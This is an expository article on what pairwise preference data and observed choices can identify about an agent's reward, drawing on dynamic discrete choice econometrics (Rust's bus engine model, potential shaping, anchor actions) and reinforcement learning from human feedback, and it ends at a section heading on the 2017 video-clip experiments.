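# What pairwise preference data can identify about an agent's objective: lessons from dynamic discrete choice econometrics

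## Reward, value, advantage and what it means to identify them

Preference learning infers what a person wants from the choices she makes between options. To train an AI system this way, developers show a rater two pieces of behaviour, such as two short clips of a simulated robot or two answers from a chatbot, and the rater picks the better one. A program fits a numerical objective to many such picks, and the developers train the system to score well on that objective. Economists have studied a similar problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. They observe people or firms choosing among a few actions over time and infer the preferences that would make those choices sensible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares that literature with the branch of machine learning that infers objectives from demonstrated behaviour. It finds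 that both fields face the same obstacle: several different preferences can explain the same behaviour equally well.

Part of the difficulty is that people can make the same choice for different kinds of reasons. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for a healthier ice cream, and one that cooked more vegetables would have misunderstood her.

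When a rater prefers one clip of behaviour to another, her choice alone doesn't show what she was judging. She may have added up the good and bad things that happened in each clip, in which case her preference would reveal reward. She may have looked ahead to what each clip was leading to, which brings in value. Or she may have judged how sound the decisions were given the starting position, which is advantage. These terms have exact meanings, and a very small example is enough to show how much the three quantities can differ.

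### Two states and two actions

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition law that gives the probability of each next state s′ from the current state s and action a. The agent receives an immediate reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 per step, so a reward three steps from now is multiplied by γ³. Economists call the reward "flow utility" and write β for the discount factor. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent receives by following it.

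The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under the best policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected V at the next state), and V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) in state s.

The advantage is the difference A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every worse one.

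Suppose there are two states, such as a corridor (state 1) and a pleasant room behind a heavy door (state 2), and two actions, stay and move. Staying always keeps the agent where it is, and moving always takes it to the other state. Waiting in the corridor gives no reward, so r(1,stay) = 0. Pushing through the door takes effort, so r(1,move) = −1. Each step spent in the room gives r(2,stay) = 1, and walking out gives r(2,move) = 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

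The best plan in the room is to stay there, which yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so V(2) = 10. From the corridor, pushing through the door gives a reward of −1 and leads to the room one step later, for a total of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Waiting forever yields 0, so V(1) = 8. The remaining entries follow by substitution.

| State | Action | Next state | r | V | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
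| 1 | stay | 1 | 0 | 8 | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| 1 | move | 2 | −1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | stay | 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | move | 1 | 0 | 10 | 7.2 | −2.8 |

Moving out of state 1 has the lowest reward of the four actions, the second-highest action value, and the highest possible advantage. Staying in state 1 and moving out of state 2 have the same action value, since both give zero reward and end in the corridor, but moving out of state 2 is a much bigger mistake because state 2 has a higher value than state 1. If the discount factor γ were below one half, the later rewards in the room would no longer make up for the negative reward of going through the door, and the best action in state 1 would be to stay.

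### How a score becomes a choice

People do not answer the same question the same way every time, so a model of their choices has to give probabilities. Nearly all work on preference data uses the Bradley–Terry model, also known as the logit model. Each option has a score u, and the probability that the rater prefers the first option is the logistic function of the difference:

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂))).

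Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of 2.8 points gives 0.94. An analyst fits the model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula does not specify how to compute the score. In preference learning the options are usually segments, which are short stretches of states and actions, and researchers have proposed several ways to score them. Partial return is the sum of the rewards inside the segment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the regret rule, which scores a segment by the sum of the advantages of its actions. Regret is minus that sum, so a rater prefers the segment with less regret. *Choice between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the value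 that the rater assigns to the segment's final state.

Marklund and Van Roy add that final value without discounting it, because they work in the limit where γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.9 it is natural to discount it, so the bootstrapped return for a one-step segment is r(s,a) + γV(s′). This equals Q(s,a) if the rater's idea of V is correct and transitions are certain. The three candidates for the score of a one-step segment are therefore r, A and Q, which are all in the table above.

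Suppose a rater compares "move in state 1" with "move in state 2". If she judges by partial return, the scores are −1 and 0, and she prefers the first with probability 0.27. If she judges by advantage, the scores are 0 and −2.8, and the probability is 0.94. If she judges by bootstrapped return, the scores are −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the probability is 0.69. With the same underlying reward, she would usually reject the first segment under partial return and nearly always choose it under advantage.

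| First segment | Second segment | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| move in 1 | move in 2 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| stay in 1 | move in 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| move in 1 | stay in 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

(Each number is the probability that the rater prefers the first segment.)

In the second row both segments start in state 1, where Q and A differ by the same amount, V(1), so regret and bootstrapped return agree. In the third row both segments end in state 2, so the final value cancels and bootstrapped return agrees with partial return. A regret rater is indifferent in that row because both actions were optimal. This suggests that it matters a good deal which segments a rater sees. In an example like this one, regret and bootstrapped return could never be distinguished using only pairs that start in the same state.

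Knox and colleagues compare two driving segments. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car escapes a likely crash with a scrape, which lowers its reward. The car that is about to crash has the higher partial return, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would not prefer that segment. The scoring rules also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return and a good final state, but buying the ticket was a poor decision, and only the regret rule scores it as one. Knox and colleagues think that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. If so, the right scoring rule could vary between data sets.

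Identification is still an open problem in current methods. *PAWS* (2026), for instance, trains on whole segments and scores each one by its summed advantage. It points out that comparing segments constrains only the sum, so many ways of dividing it among the individual steps fit the comparisons equally well.

Econometricians apply the logistic formula to the agent's own choices among actions. These choices look random because the agent reacts to temporary circumstances that the analyst cannot see. As Rawat and Rust explain, a standard assumption about those circumstances makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), with the scale of the noise set to 1. V(s) is then a smoothed maximum, the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over the actions, and the advantage equals the logarithm of the choice probability. This advantage is always below zero, even for the most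 popular action, because V(s) sums over all the actions and so exceeds each Q(s,a). The table above uses the ordinary maximum for V(s) instead.

### Potential shaping

Very different rewards can call for the same behaviour. The best-known way to produce such rewards is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a safe way to give a learning agent extra hints. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward by

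r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent collects γΦ(s′) for the state it enters and pays Φ(s) for the state it leaves. To see why this changes nothing about what it should do, follow it through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra terms with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the work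 done along a path depends only on its endpoints.

Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both Q(s,a) and V(s), so the advantage does not change. Here are two shaped versions of the running example.

| State | Action | Original r | Shaped with Φ = (0, 10) | Shaped with Φ = (8, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | move | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | move | 0 | −10 | −2.8 |

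The first shaped reward seems to describe an agent that loves going through the door one way, hates going back, and is indifferent to the room itself. The original agent dislikes the door and enjoys the room, but both agents will go through the door and stay in the room. In the second shaped reward, the potential is the value function V, and the result is the advantage column above. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to explain why a program that mistakes advantages for rewards can still learn good behaviour. In the original environment, a correct table of advantages is a shaped reward and so has the same optimal policies. The agent also doesn't need to plan, since the best action in each state is the one with the highest entry.

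With a constant potential of Φ = −10 in both states, shaping adds 1 to the reward of every step, so an agent that walks in circles collects a bonus at each step. This does not make circling more attractive, because every other policy collects the same bonuses, worth 10 in total. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement on this point: steps around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but the telescoping sum prevents looping from raising an agent's return relative to other policies.

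Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that potential shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes of this kind that are safe in every environment. Any other added reward leads to worse behaviour under some transition law. In a particular environment, some other changes are usually safe too, because small changes to the reward of a bad action don't make it optimal.

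### What it means to identify an objective

An object is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. Two objectives that imply the same data are observationally equivalent, so no amount of that data can distinguish them.

With unlimited comparisons of one-step segments under the Bradley–Terry model, the analyst learns each choice probability P exactly, and the log odds, log(P/(1 − P)), give the difference between the two segments' scores. Adding a constant to every score leaves these differences unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine the scores' absolute level. They don't determine the scale either, because more noise in the rater's choices and proportionally larger scores would produce the same probabilities. Analysts therefore use normalizations, which are restrictions that pick one objective from an observationally equivalent set, such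 as fixing the noise at a standard level or setting one score to zero.

Some normalizations are assumptions about the world rather than harmless conventions. A common one in econometrics is to assume that the reward for one action, called the anchor action, is known in every state. Suppose an analyst watches an agent in the corridor and the room, knows its advantages and the discount factor, and assumes that staying has zero reward in both states. The only reward function that fits is the one in the table above with 8 for moving in state 1 and −10 for moving in state 2. It fits perfectly but is wrong, because the true reward for staying in the room is 1. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous" for that reason. Without the anchor, she could not tell which of the entire family of shaped rewards was the true one, and neither can anyone else who infers rewards from choices alone.

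The scoring rule is an equally important assumption. The regret rater prefers "move in state 1" to "move in state 2" with probability 0.94. An analyst who assumes partial return will conclude that the first action's reward is 2.8 higher than the second's, when it is actually 1 lower. More comparisons will not expose the error, because a regret rater with reward r has the same choice probabilities for every pair as a partial-return rater whose reward equals A. But data from a partial-return rater with the original rewards would contradict the regret rule, given enough comparisons across states. The maximum advantage in every state is zero, whereas these rewards have a maximum of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, so adding the same constant to all of them cannot turn them into advantages.

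Finally, identifying the reward depends partly on the logistic formula itself. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who attend to some differences more than others and who lean towards a default answer in particular pairs. If the default can vary freely from pair to pair, any reward fits the data. For example, if a rater chooses the first option with probability 0.27, the logistic formula gives a score difference of −1. A reward that puts the first option 5 points ahead fits equally well if the rater has a bias of 6 points against it. A larger neural network or more samples of the same kind would not help.

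These limits may matter less in practice than they seem to, because an analyst seldom needs the exact reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat a kind of data as sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that imply the same data also give the same answer for that purpose. Comparisons that determine the reward only up to potential shaping are sufficient for finding the best policy in the original environment, but not for determining whether the agent enjoys the room. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) likewise first describes the class of rewards that imply the same comparisons, then examines which guarantees hold across that class.

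Papers use "identifiable" in different senses. Knox and colleagues prove that their regret model is identifiable in the sense that unlimited comparisons would recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Under the stricter definition, the regret rater's answers in the running example identify her advantages but not her reward, because all three rewards in the shaping table have the same advantages and so produce the same answers.

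### When the environment changes

The difference between a reward and an advantage begins to matter when the agent leaves the environment in which the choices were made. Suppose the door jams, so that moving from state 1 still gives a reward of −1 for the effort but now leaves the agent in the corridor. An agent that knows the true reward can replan. Staying gives 0 and pushing gives −1, so it stays. An agent that treats the old advantages as its reward assigns −0.8 to staying and 0 to pushing, so it pushes at the jammed door forever, for a true return of −10 when it could have had 0. The old advantage of pushing was high only because pushing led to the room. Marklund and Van Roy make the general point that advantages rank policies correctly under the transition law that produced them, but are not guaranteed to do so under another.

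This is consistent with the proof that shaping is safe, which, as Jenner and colleagues stress, holds under all transition laws. The proof computes the shaping term from the state the agent actually reaches. With Φ = (0, 10), a push that ends in the corridor earns −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1, and the agent rightly gives up. A table that lists one number per state and action cannot make this adjustment, because its entry of 8 for the push already includes the old destination.

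Storing a reward for each combination of state, action and next state would avoid the problem only if the data were informative about the new combinations. Before the door jammed, no one ever saw a push end in the corridor, so no comparison of possible segments could have included that transition. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, and the data reveal no more than action values do, a learned reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any average wherever the transition law has changed.

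## Bus engine replacement: what observed choices reveal

The best-known study in dynamic discrete choice is Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month which buses should get a new engine, and Rust used those decisions to infer Zurcher's costs. Operations researchers normally start from known costs and calculate the best replacement rule. Rust solved the "inverse" problem by assuming that Zurcher's rule was already the best one and looking for the costs that would make it so. The data are an agent's own actions, not comparisons between segments. Since the agent has to live with the consequences, his forecasts of later reward are bound to influence those actions.

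### Harold Zurcher's costs

Zurcher gave Rust maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with a monthly odometer reading for each bus and a diary of repairs. He had replaced 124 engines, on average after about 216,000 miles, though some lasted little more than 80,000 miles and others nearly 390,000. Rust estimated his model on the 104 buses the company had bought most recently, because he knew their engine replacement costs and the buses within each group had similar workloads.

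The state in the model is x, the mileage since the last replacement, and Zurcher has two actions, keep and replace. In the economist Fedor Iskhakov's teaching version of the model, keeping the engine gives a reward of −c(x), where c(x) is the expected monthly operating cost. Replacing it gives −RC − c(0), where RC is the replacement cost and c(0) is the operating cost of a fresh engine, and resets the mileage to zero. If Zurcher keeps the engine, the mileage rises by a random amount, whose distribution the analyst can estimate from the odometer readings.

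The operating cost includes fuel, insurance, maintenance and Zurcher's own estimate of the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. Rust had no record of breakdowns, so he could not separate their probability from their cost. A 2% chance of losing $5,000 and a 4% chance of losing $2,500 both add $100 to the expected monthly cost, so they would lead Zurcher to the same decisions. His decisions reveal more about how fast the total cost grows. Replacing an engine cost about $9,500 on the newest buses and $7,500 on a group of 1975 buses, yet Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust inferred that operating costs rise faster with mileage on the newer buses.

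To estimate the costs, a program starts with trial values for RC and the slope of c, and computes how often an optimizing manager with those costs would replace an engine at each mileage. It then calculates how probable the recorded decisions would be under those values, adjusts the values, and repeats. The discount factor stays fixed throughout. Rust set it to 0.9999 per month in his main results, so a dollar a year from now counts for almost as much as a dollar today.

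Lau (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, re-estimated the model for the 1975 buses under several discount factors. Lau divided mileage into 90 bins and assumed that operating cost rises by the same amount from each bin to the next. Lau also predicted what would happen if that amount fell by 10%.

| Discount factor | Replacement cost | Operating cost per bin | Replacement probability in bin 90 after the cut | Gain in value from the cut |
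|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.982 | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.310 |
| 0.95 | 8.572 | 0.005 | 0.078 | 0.373 |
| 0.99 | 9.640 | 0.003 | 0.064 | 0.927 |
| 0.9999 | 10.208 | 0.002 | 0.060 | 73.086 |

(Costs and gains are in units set by the size of the model's random shocks. The gain is an average over the 90 bins.)

With a monthly discount factor of 0.85, a dollar a year from now is worth only 14 cents. A manager that impatient would pay for a new engine only if it saved a lot each month, so the estimated operating cost is about six times as high as at 0.9999. Zurcher's total gain from cheaper maintenance is over 200 times as large at 0.9999 as at 0.85, largely because a patient manager counts more months. Expressed as a constant monthly payment, the gain is 0.047 at 0.85 and 0.007 at 0.9999, which is still a sixfold difference.

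The units of the estimates are also a normalization. If the replacement cost of 10.208 corresponds to the $7,513 that Zurcher reported for these buses, one unit is worth $736. At a discount factor of 0.85, one unit would be worth $941. Without the garage's own cost figures, the analyst could not convert any of the estimates into dollars.

### From unseen shocks to choice probabilities

Zurcher replaced engines at very different mileages, so the model assumes that he also responded to things missing from the records, such as an odd noise or an idle mechanic. These unrecorded factors add a shock ε(a) to the reward of each action, and Zurcher takes the action with the highest total, Q(s,a) + ε(a). The shocks have mean zero, follow a Gumbel (type I extreme-value) distribution, and are independent across actions and months.

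Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the choice probabilities in full, but the main step is short. With Gumbel shocks, the probability density for action a having a total of x while every other total is below x is, apart from a constant shift in x,

exp(Q(s,a)) × e^(−x) × exp(−S e^(−x)), where S is the sum of exp(Q(s,b)) over all actions b.

Only the first factor depends on a. Integrating over x therefore gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)):

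π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / S.

The highest total has a mean of log S. This is what the agent can expect from state s before seeing the shocks, so it is the value of the state:

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over the actions, and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected V at the next state).

These two lines together form the soft Bellman equation. A program can solve it by starting from any guess for V and substituting repeatedly, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

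The independence assumption is strong. If an engine develops a knock that lasts for months, the shocks in those months are related and the formula no longer holds. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say economists make it to keep the computation manageable.

Machine-learning researchers derived the same equations from different assumptions. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the agent sees no shocks. It chooses a probability for each action and receives the reward plus a bonus equal to the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. To maximize Σ π(a)Q(a) plus this bonus, the agent must make Q(a) − log π(a) the same for every action. That again makes π(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)), and the maximum is again log S.

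Kang proves that the two models imply the same behaviour for the same reward and discount factor, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. The entropy bonus in one model corresponds to the shocks in the other. When the agent chooses action a in state s, the shock to that action averages −log π(a|s), and averaging this over the agent's choices in that state gives the entropy. For example, if Zurcher replaces 6% of engines at some mileage, the shock to replacement averages 2.8 units when he replaces one. This shock represents circumstances missing from the records. Rawat and Rust prefer to explain the choices by such circumstances rather than by an entropy bonus, since they see no clear reason why people would care about the randomness of their own behaviour.

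### What the probabilities determine

With unlimited data, the analyst knows π(a|s) for every state the agent visits. Taking logarithms of the choice formula gives

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

The Hotz–Miller inversion, named after the economists who published it in 1993, converts choice probabilities into differences in action values. If Zurcher replaces 6% of engines at some mileage, then log(0.06/0.94) = −2.75, so replacing has an action value 2.75 lower than keeping. The inversion does not show how much of this gap is due to the price of the engine and how much to the savings it would bring later. It also does not show how action values at one mileage compare with those at another.

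With 90 mileage bins and two actions, there are 180 rewards to find, but the two choice probabilities in each bin add up to 1, so the data supply only 90 independent numbers. In general, there are |S| × |A| rewards and |S| × (|A| − 1) free probabilities, which leaves one unknown per state. This gap remains even after the analyst assumes a discount factor and rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs about the transition law are correct.

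The free numbers, one per state, form a potential function. Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) studied this ambiguity. In the logit model it is exactly potential shaping, meaning that two rewards imply the same choice probabilities if and only if one is a shaped version of the other.

Suppose first that r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where E is the average over next states. Try Ṽ = V − Φ as the new value function. The new action values are

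Q̃(s,a) = r̃(s,a) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

Subtracting Φ(s) from every action value in a state lowers the log of the summed exponentials by Φ(s), so Ṽ solves the soft Bellman equation. The differences between action values stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities.

Now suppose instead that r and r̃ imply the same probabilities. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), it follows that Q − V = Q̃ − Ṽ. Define Φ as V − Ṽ, which makes Q̃ = Q − Φ. Then

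r̃(s,a) = Q̃(s,a) − γE[Ṽ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) − γE[V(s′)] + γE[Φ(s′)] = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

which is a shaped version of r. This is a tighter result than the one for optimal policies, where small changes to the reward of a bad action often make no difference. A logit agent sometimes takes bad actions, and how often it does so shows how bad they are.

Setting Φ = V makes the shaped reward r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = log π(a|s). An analyst can therefore use the logarithms of the observed choice probabilities as rewards and fit the data perfectly. The exponentials of these rewards sum to 1 in every state, so the soft value is log 1 = 0 everywhere. An agent with this reward expects the same value from every future state and takes each action with probability π(a|s).

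That is true under any transition law and any discount factor. With log π as his reward, Zurcher would never change his habits, even if engines began to wear out twice as fast. He could also have been myopic, caring only about the current month, and left the same record. Rust tested whether Zurcher was myopic, and *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* replicates the tests with essentially the same p-values. These tests are possible only because the model restricts the shape of the cost function in a way that rules out log π as a reward.

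### Anchor actions

Assuming a reward for one action, the anchor, picks out one of these equivalent rewards, and Kang then recovers the rewards of the other actions in three steps. The steps below use the earlier example of the corridor (state 1) and the pleasant room (state 2), with staying as the anchor and its reward assumed to be 0. They use the optimal advantages from that example in place of the log probabilities, which are their counterparts in the logit model.

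1. Differences in log π give differences in Q within each state. Moving is 0.8 better than staying in the corridor and 2.8 worse than staying in the room.
2. At the anchor action, Q(s,anchor) equals V(s) + log π(anchor|s), and it also equals 0 + γE[V(s′)]. Setting these equal gives V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor|s), in which only V is unknown. Staying leaves the agent where it is, so V(1) = 0.9 V(1) + 0.8 and V(2) = 0.9 V(2) + 0. The solutions are V(1) = 8 and V(2) = 0.
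3. The remaining rewards follow from r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. Moving out of the corridor gets 0 + 8 − 0 = 8, and moving out of the room gets −2.8 + 0 − 0.9 × 8 = −10.

These rewards, together with the two zeros for staying, match those the same anchor gave earlier. The true rewards for staying and leaving are 0 and −1 in the corridor and 1 and 0 in the room. Exact logit probabilities would give the same four numbers, because the error comes entirely from the anchor. Staying in the room earns 1 per step, which adds up to 10 over time. The analyst assumes it earns 0, which makes the room's value 10 too low. The procedure offsets this by adding 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for entering the room and subtracting 10 from the reward for leaving it.

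Kang describes the anchor as a normalization and not a restriction. This is right in the sense that, whatever the choice probabilities, some reward with a zero anchor fits them. But the anchor excludes nearly all the rewards that could have produced those probabilities, including the true one in this case. *Identification and Anchors*, a page in the documentation for econirl, a software package for these models, lists what users should check before they interpret a fitted reward and includes a warning that choices can't prove an anchor correct.

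The damage from a wrong anchor depends on how its error varies between states. Suppose replacing an engine gives a reward of −10.2 at every mileage and the analyst assumes 0. The procedure then adds 10.2 to all the rewards in the model, which would not change a decision in any environment. Lau's version of the model contains such a shift, since it treats RC as a reward for keeping the old engine instead of a cost of replacing it. But if the garage could sell old engines for parts and got more for those with low mileage, the true reward for replacing would fall with mileage. An analyst who assumed it was constant would then get the operating costs wrong.

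Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialized fiction readers by Lee and colleagues. A reader can always quit the series, and then she no longer pays for it or enjoys it, so it is reasonable to set the reward for quitting, and for everything afterward, to zero.

Machine-learning researchers sometimes assume instead that the reward depends only on the state. Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. If only states mattered, the agent's preference for being in the room next rather than in the corridor would be equally strong wherever it started. In the example the preference is 0.8 from the corridor and 2.8 from the room, so no such reward fits. Even a reward that depends only on the state can be hard to recover. Kang examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour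 from a learner's and splits its score into a reward and a potential. The split is reliable only if transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches an exact optimum.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, generalize the anchor. Their analyst fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy ν:

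Σ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), where g is a known function.

An ordinary anchor is the case where ν always picks the same action. If ν picks all actions equally often and g is zero, the rewards in each state must sum to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function meets the condition and fits the behaviour. To find it, the analyst treats log π(a|s) − g(s) as a reward and calculates the value of taking each action once and following ν afterwards. She then subtracts the average of these values under ν in each state from each value in that state, and adds g(s).

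With equal weights and g = 0, the example's rewards for staying and moving are 0.05 and −0.05 in the corridor, and 0.95 and −0.95 in the room. These are still wrong because the true averages are −0.5 and 0.5. If g were set to those averages, the method would return the true reward exactly. van der Laan and colleagues suggest that g could come from a separate data set that records rewards for actions drawn from the reference policy. A bus company's accounts might contain such averages even if they never listed the cost of each decision.

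### Which predictions survive a wrong anchor

If the door jams, the recovered reward is misleading in the same way the advantages were earlier. Under the true reward, the agent should stay in the corridor, but under the recovered one each push still earns 8. An analyst who relied on the recovered reward would expect the agent to push forever for a return of 80, when the true return is −10.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that data can determine the answer to a counterfactual question even when they do not determine the reward. Their framework covers changes in payoffs and in the set of available actions, among others. They apply it to a simulated model of firms entering and leaving a market and to an empirical model of agricultural land use, and in both they find that the data identify some counterfactuals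 but not others.

Whether the analyst can predict the effect of a changed payoff depends on what she knows about the change. Suppose the door gets heavier, so that the reward for going through it falls from −1 to −10. If she knows that the reward has fallen by 9, she subtracts 9 from her recovered 8 and gets −1. Staying is worth 0, so she correctly predicts that the agent will stay, since the true value of going through is −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1. But if she knows only that the effort is ten times as great, she multiplies 8 by 10 and wrongly predicts that the agent will be keener to go through. Two equivalent rewards stay equivalent when the same known amount is added to both, but usually not when the reward of a single action is multiplied. The 10% cut in operating costs that Lau studied is a multiplication, so the predictions depend on the assumed form of the cost function as well as on the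 discount factor.

Predictions about the effect of removing an action still hold if the other actions lead to the same states as before. Van der Laan and colleagues prove this for an agent that replans with fewer options, as when a platform withdraws a product or a hospital limits the treatments it offers. By the same reasoning, an analyst could predict how Zurcher would respond to a ban on replacing engines before 100,000 miles without knowing which of the equivalent rewards was his.

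Because potential shaping shifts every policy's return equally, the data also identify how much better one policy is than another. van der Laan and colleagues therefore compare policies using log π in place of the unknown reward, and derive confidence intervals for the comparison. They stress that this works only with the agent's own discount factor and the original transition law. The next table shows how much better it is, starting in the corridor, to go to the room and stay there than to wait in the corridor forever.

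| Reward used in the comparison | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8 | 0 |
| Optimal advantages (in place of log π) | 8 | 1.6 |
| Reward recovered with staying set to 0 | 8 | 8 |

All three rewards give the right answer at the agent's own discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5 they give three different answers, and the agent's choices at 0.9 don't show which is correct.

Many applications only need a reward that works in the original environment. Rawat and Rust report that a Google Maps project inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. To recommend routes on roads that people already use, the system needs to rank those routes correctly, and an equivalent reward does this as well as the true one.

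### Human feedback as dynamic choice

Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply the econometric model to training an AI system. Their data record the states a person visited and the actions she chose, but not her rewards. They assume that she follows the logit rule with Gumbel shocks and discounts the future by a factor γ, which can be as low as 0 if she is completely myopic. The system they want to train is instead meant to maximize total undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps, H.

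Li and colleagues' algorithm first fits action values to the person's choices by maximum likelihood. It then subtracts the discounted value of the next state from each action value to get a reward. Finally, it plans with that reward, penalising actions where the data are thin so that the resulting policy avoids them. Li and colleagues prove that this policy's shortfall from the best possible return shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The proof requires rewards and expected future values to be linear in known features. It also requires the person's behaviour to cover the situations that arise under the best policy, though not every possible situation.

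The bound contains a factor of e^H, which is about 22,000 for a ten-step task, and Li and colleagues leave open whether anyone can improve it. The factor arises because the algorithm infers action values from choice probabilities. If one action is worth H less than another, the person takes it only about once in e^H choices, so measuring the difference may require a very large sample.

To identify the action values, Li and colleagues assume that one action a₀ has Q(s,a₀) = 0 in every state, and remark that this does not affect the rest of their analysis. The assumption is stronger than an ordinary anchor, which fixes only the immediate reward. Because all rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, an action value of zero means that the action earns nothing and, unless the person is completely myopic, that she can earn nothing afterwards. Quitting a task would fit this description, but few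 other actions would. A wrong anchor would do no harm if the person and the system gave later rewards the same weight, because potential shaping would then preserve the best policy. If she discounts and the system does not, equivalent rewards can rank policies differently, as in the table above, and the guarantee then depends on Q(s,a₀) really being zero in every state.

Most human feedback instead comes from a rater who compares two finished segments. An agent such as Zurcher chooses among the actions available in one state before knowing how they will turn out, so every choice depends partly on a forecast of later reward. The rater already knows what happened in each segment, and the two segments can begin in different states. If she judges by partial return, comparing "stay in the corridor" with "stay in the room" reveals that the second has a reward 1 higher. The agent's own choices in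 the original environment could never reveal this, however many the analyst recorded.

If the rater judges by partial return, one-step comparisons of this kind would determine 179 independent differences among the 180 rewards in the bus model, leaving only a constant unknown. Zurcher's decisions supply only 90 numbers. If the rater judges by regret, her comparisons reveal only advantages, so they provide no more information about the reward than Zurcher's decisions do.

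## Comparisons of short video clips scored by summed reward

The standard source for the partial-return rule is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters pairs of short video clips and assumed that raters would tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If that assumption holds, we can learn much more about the reward from the comparisons than from an agent's own actions.

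### The 2017 experiments

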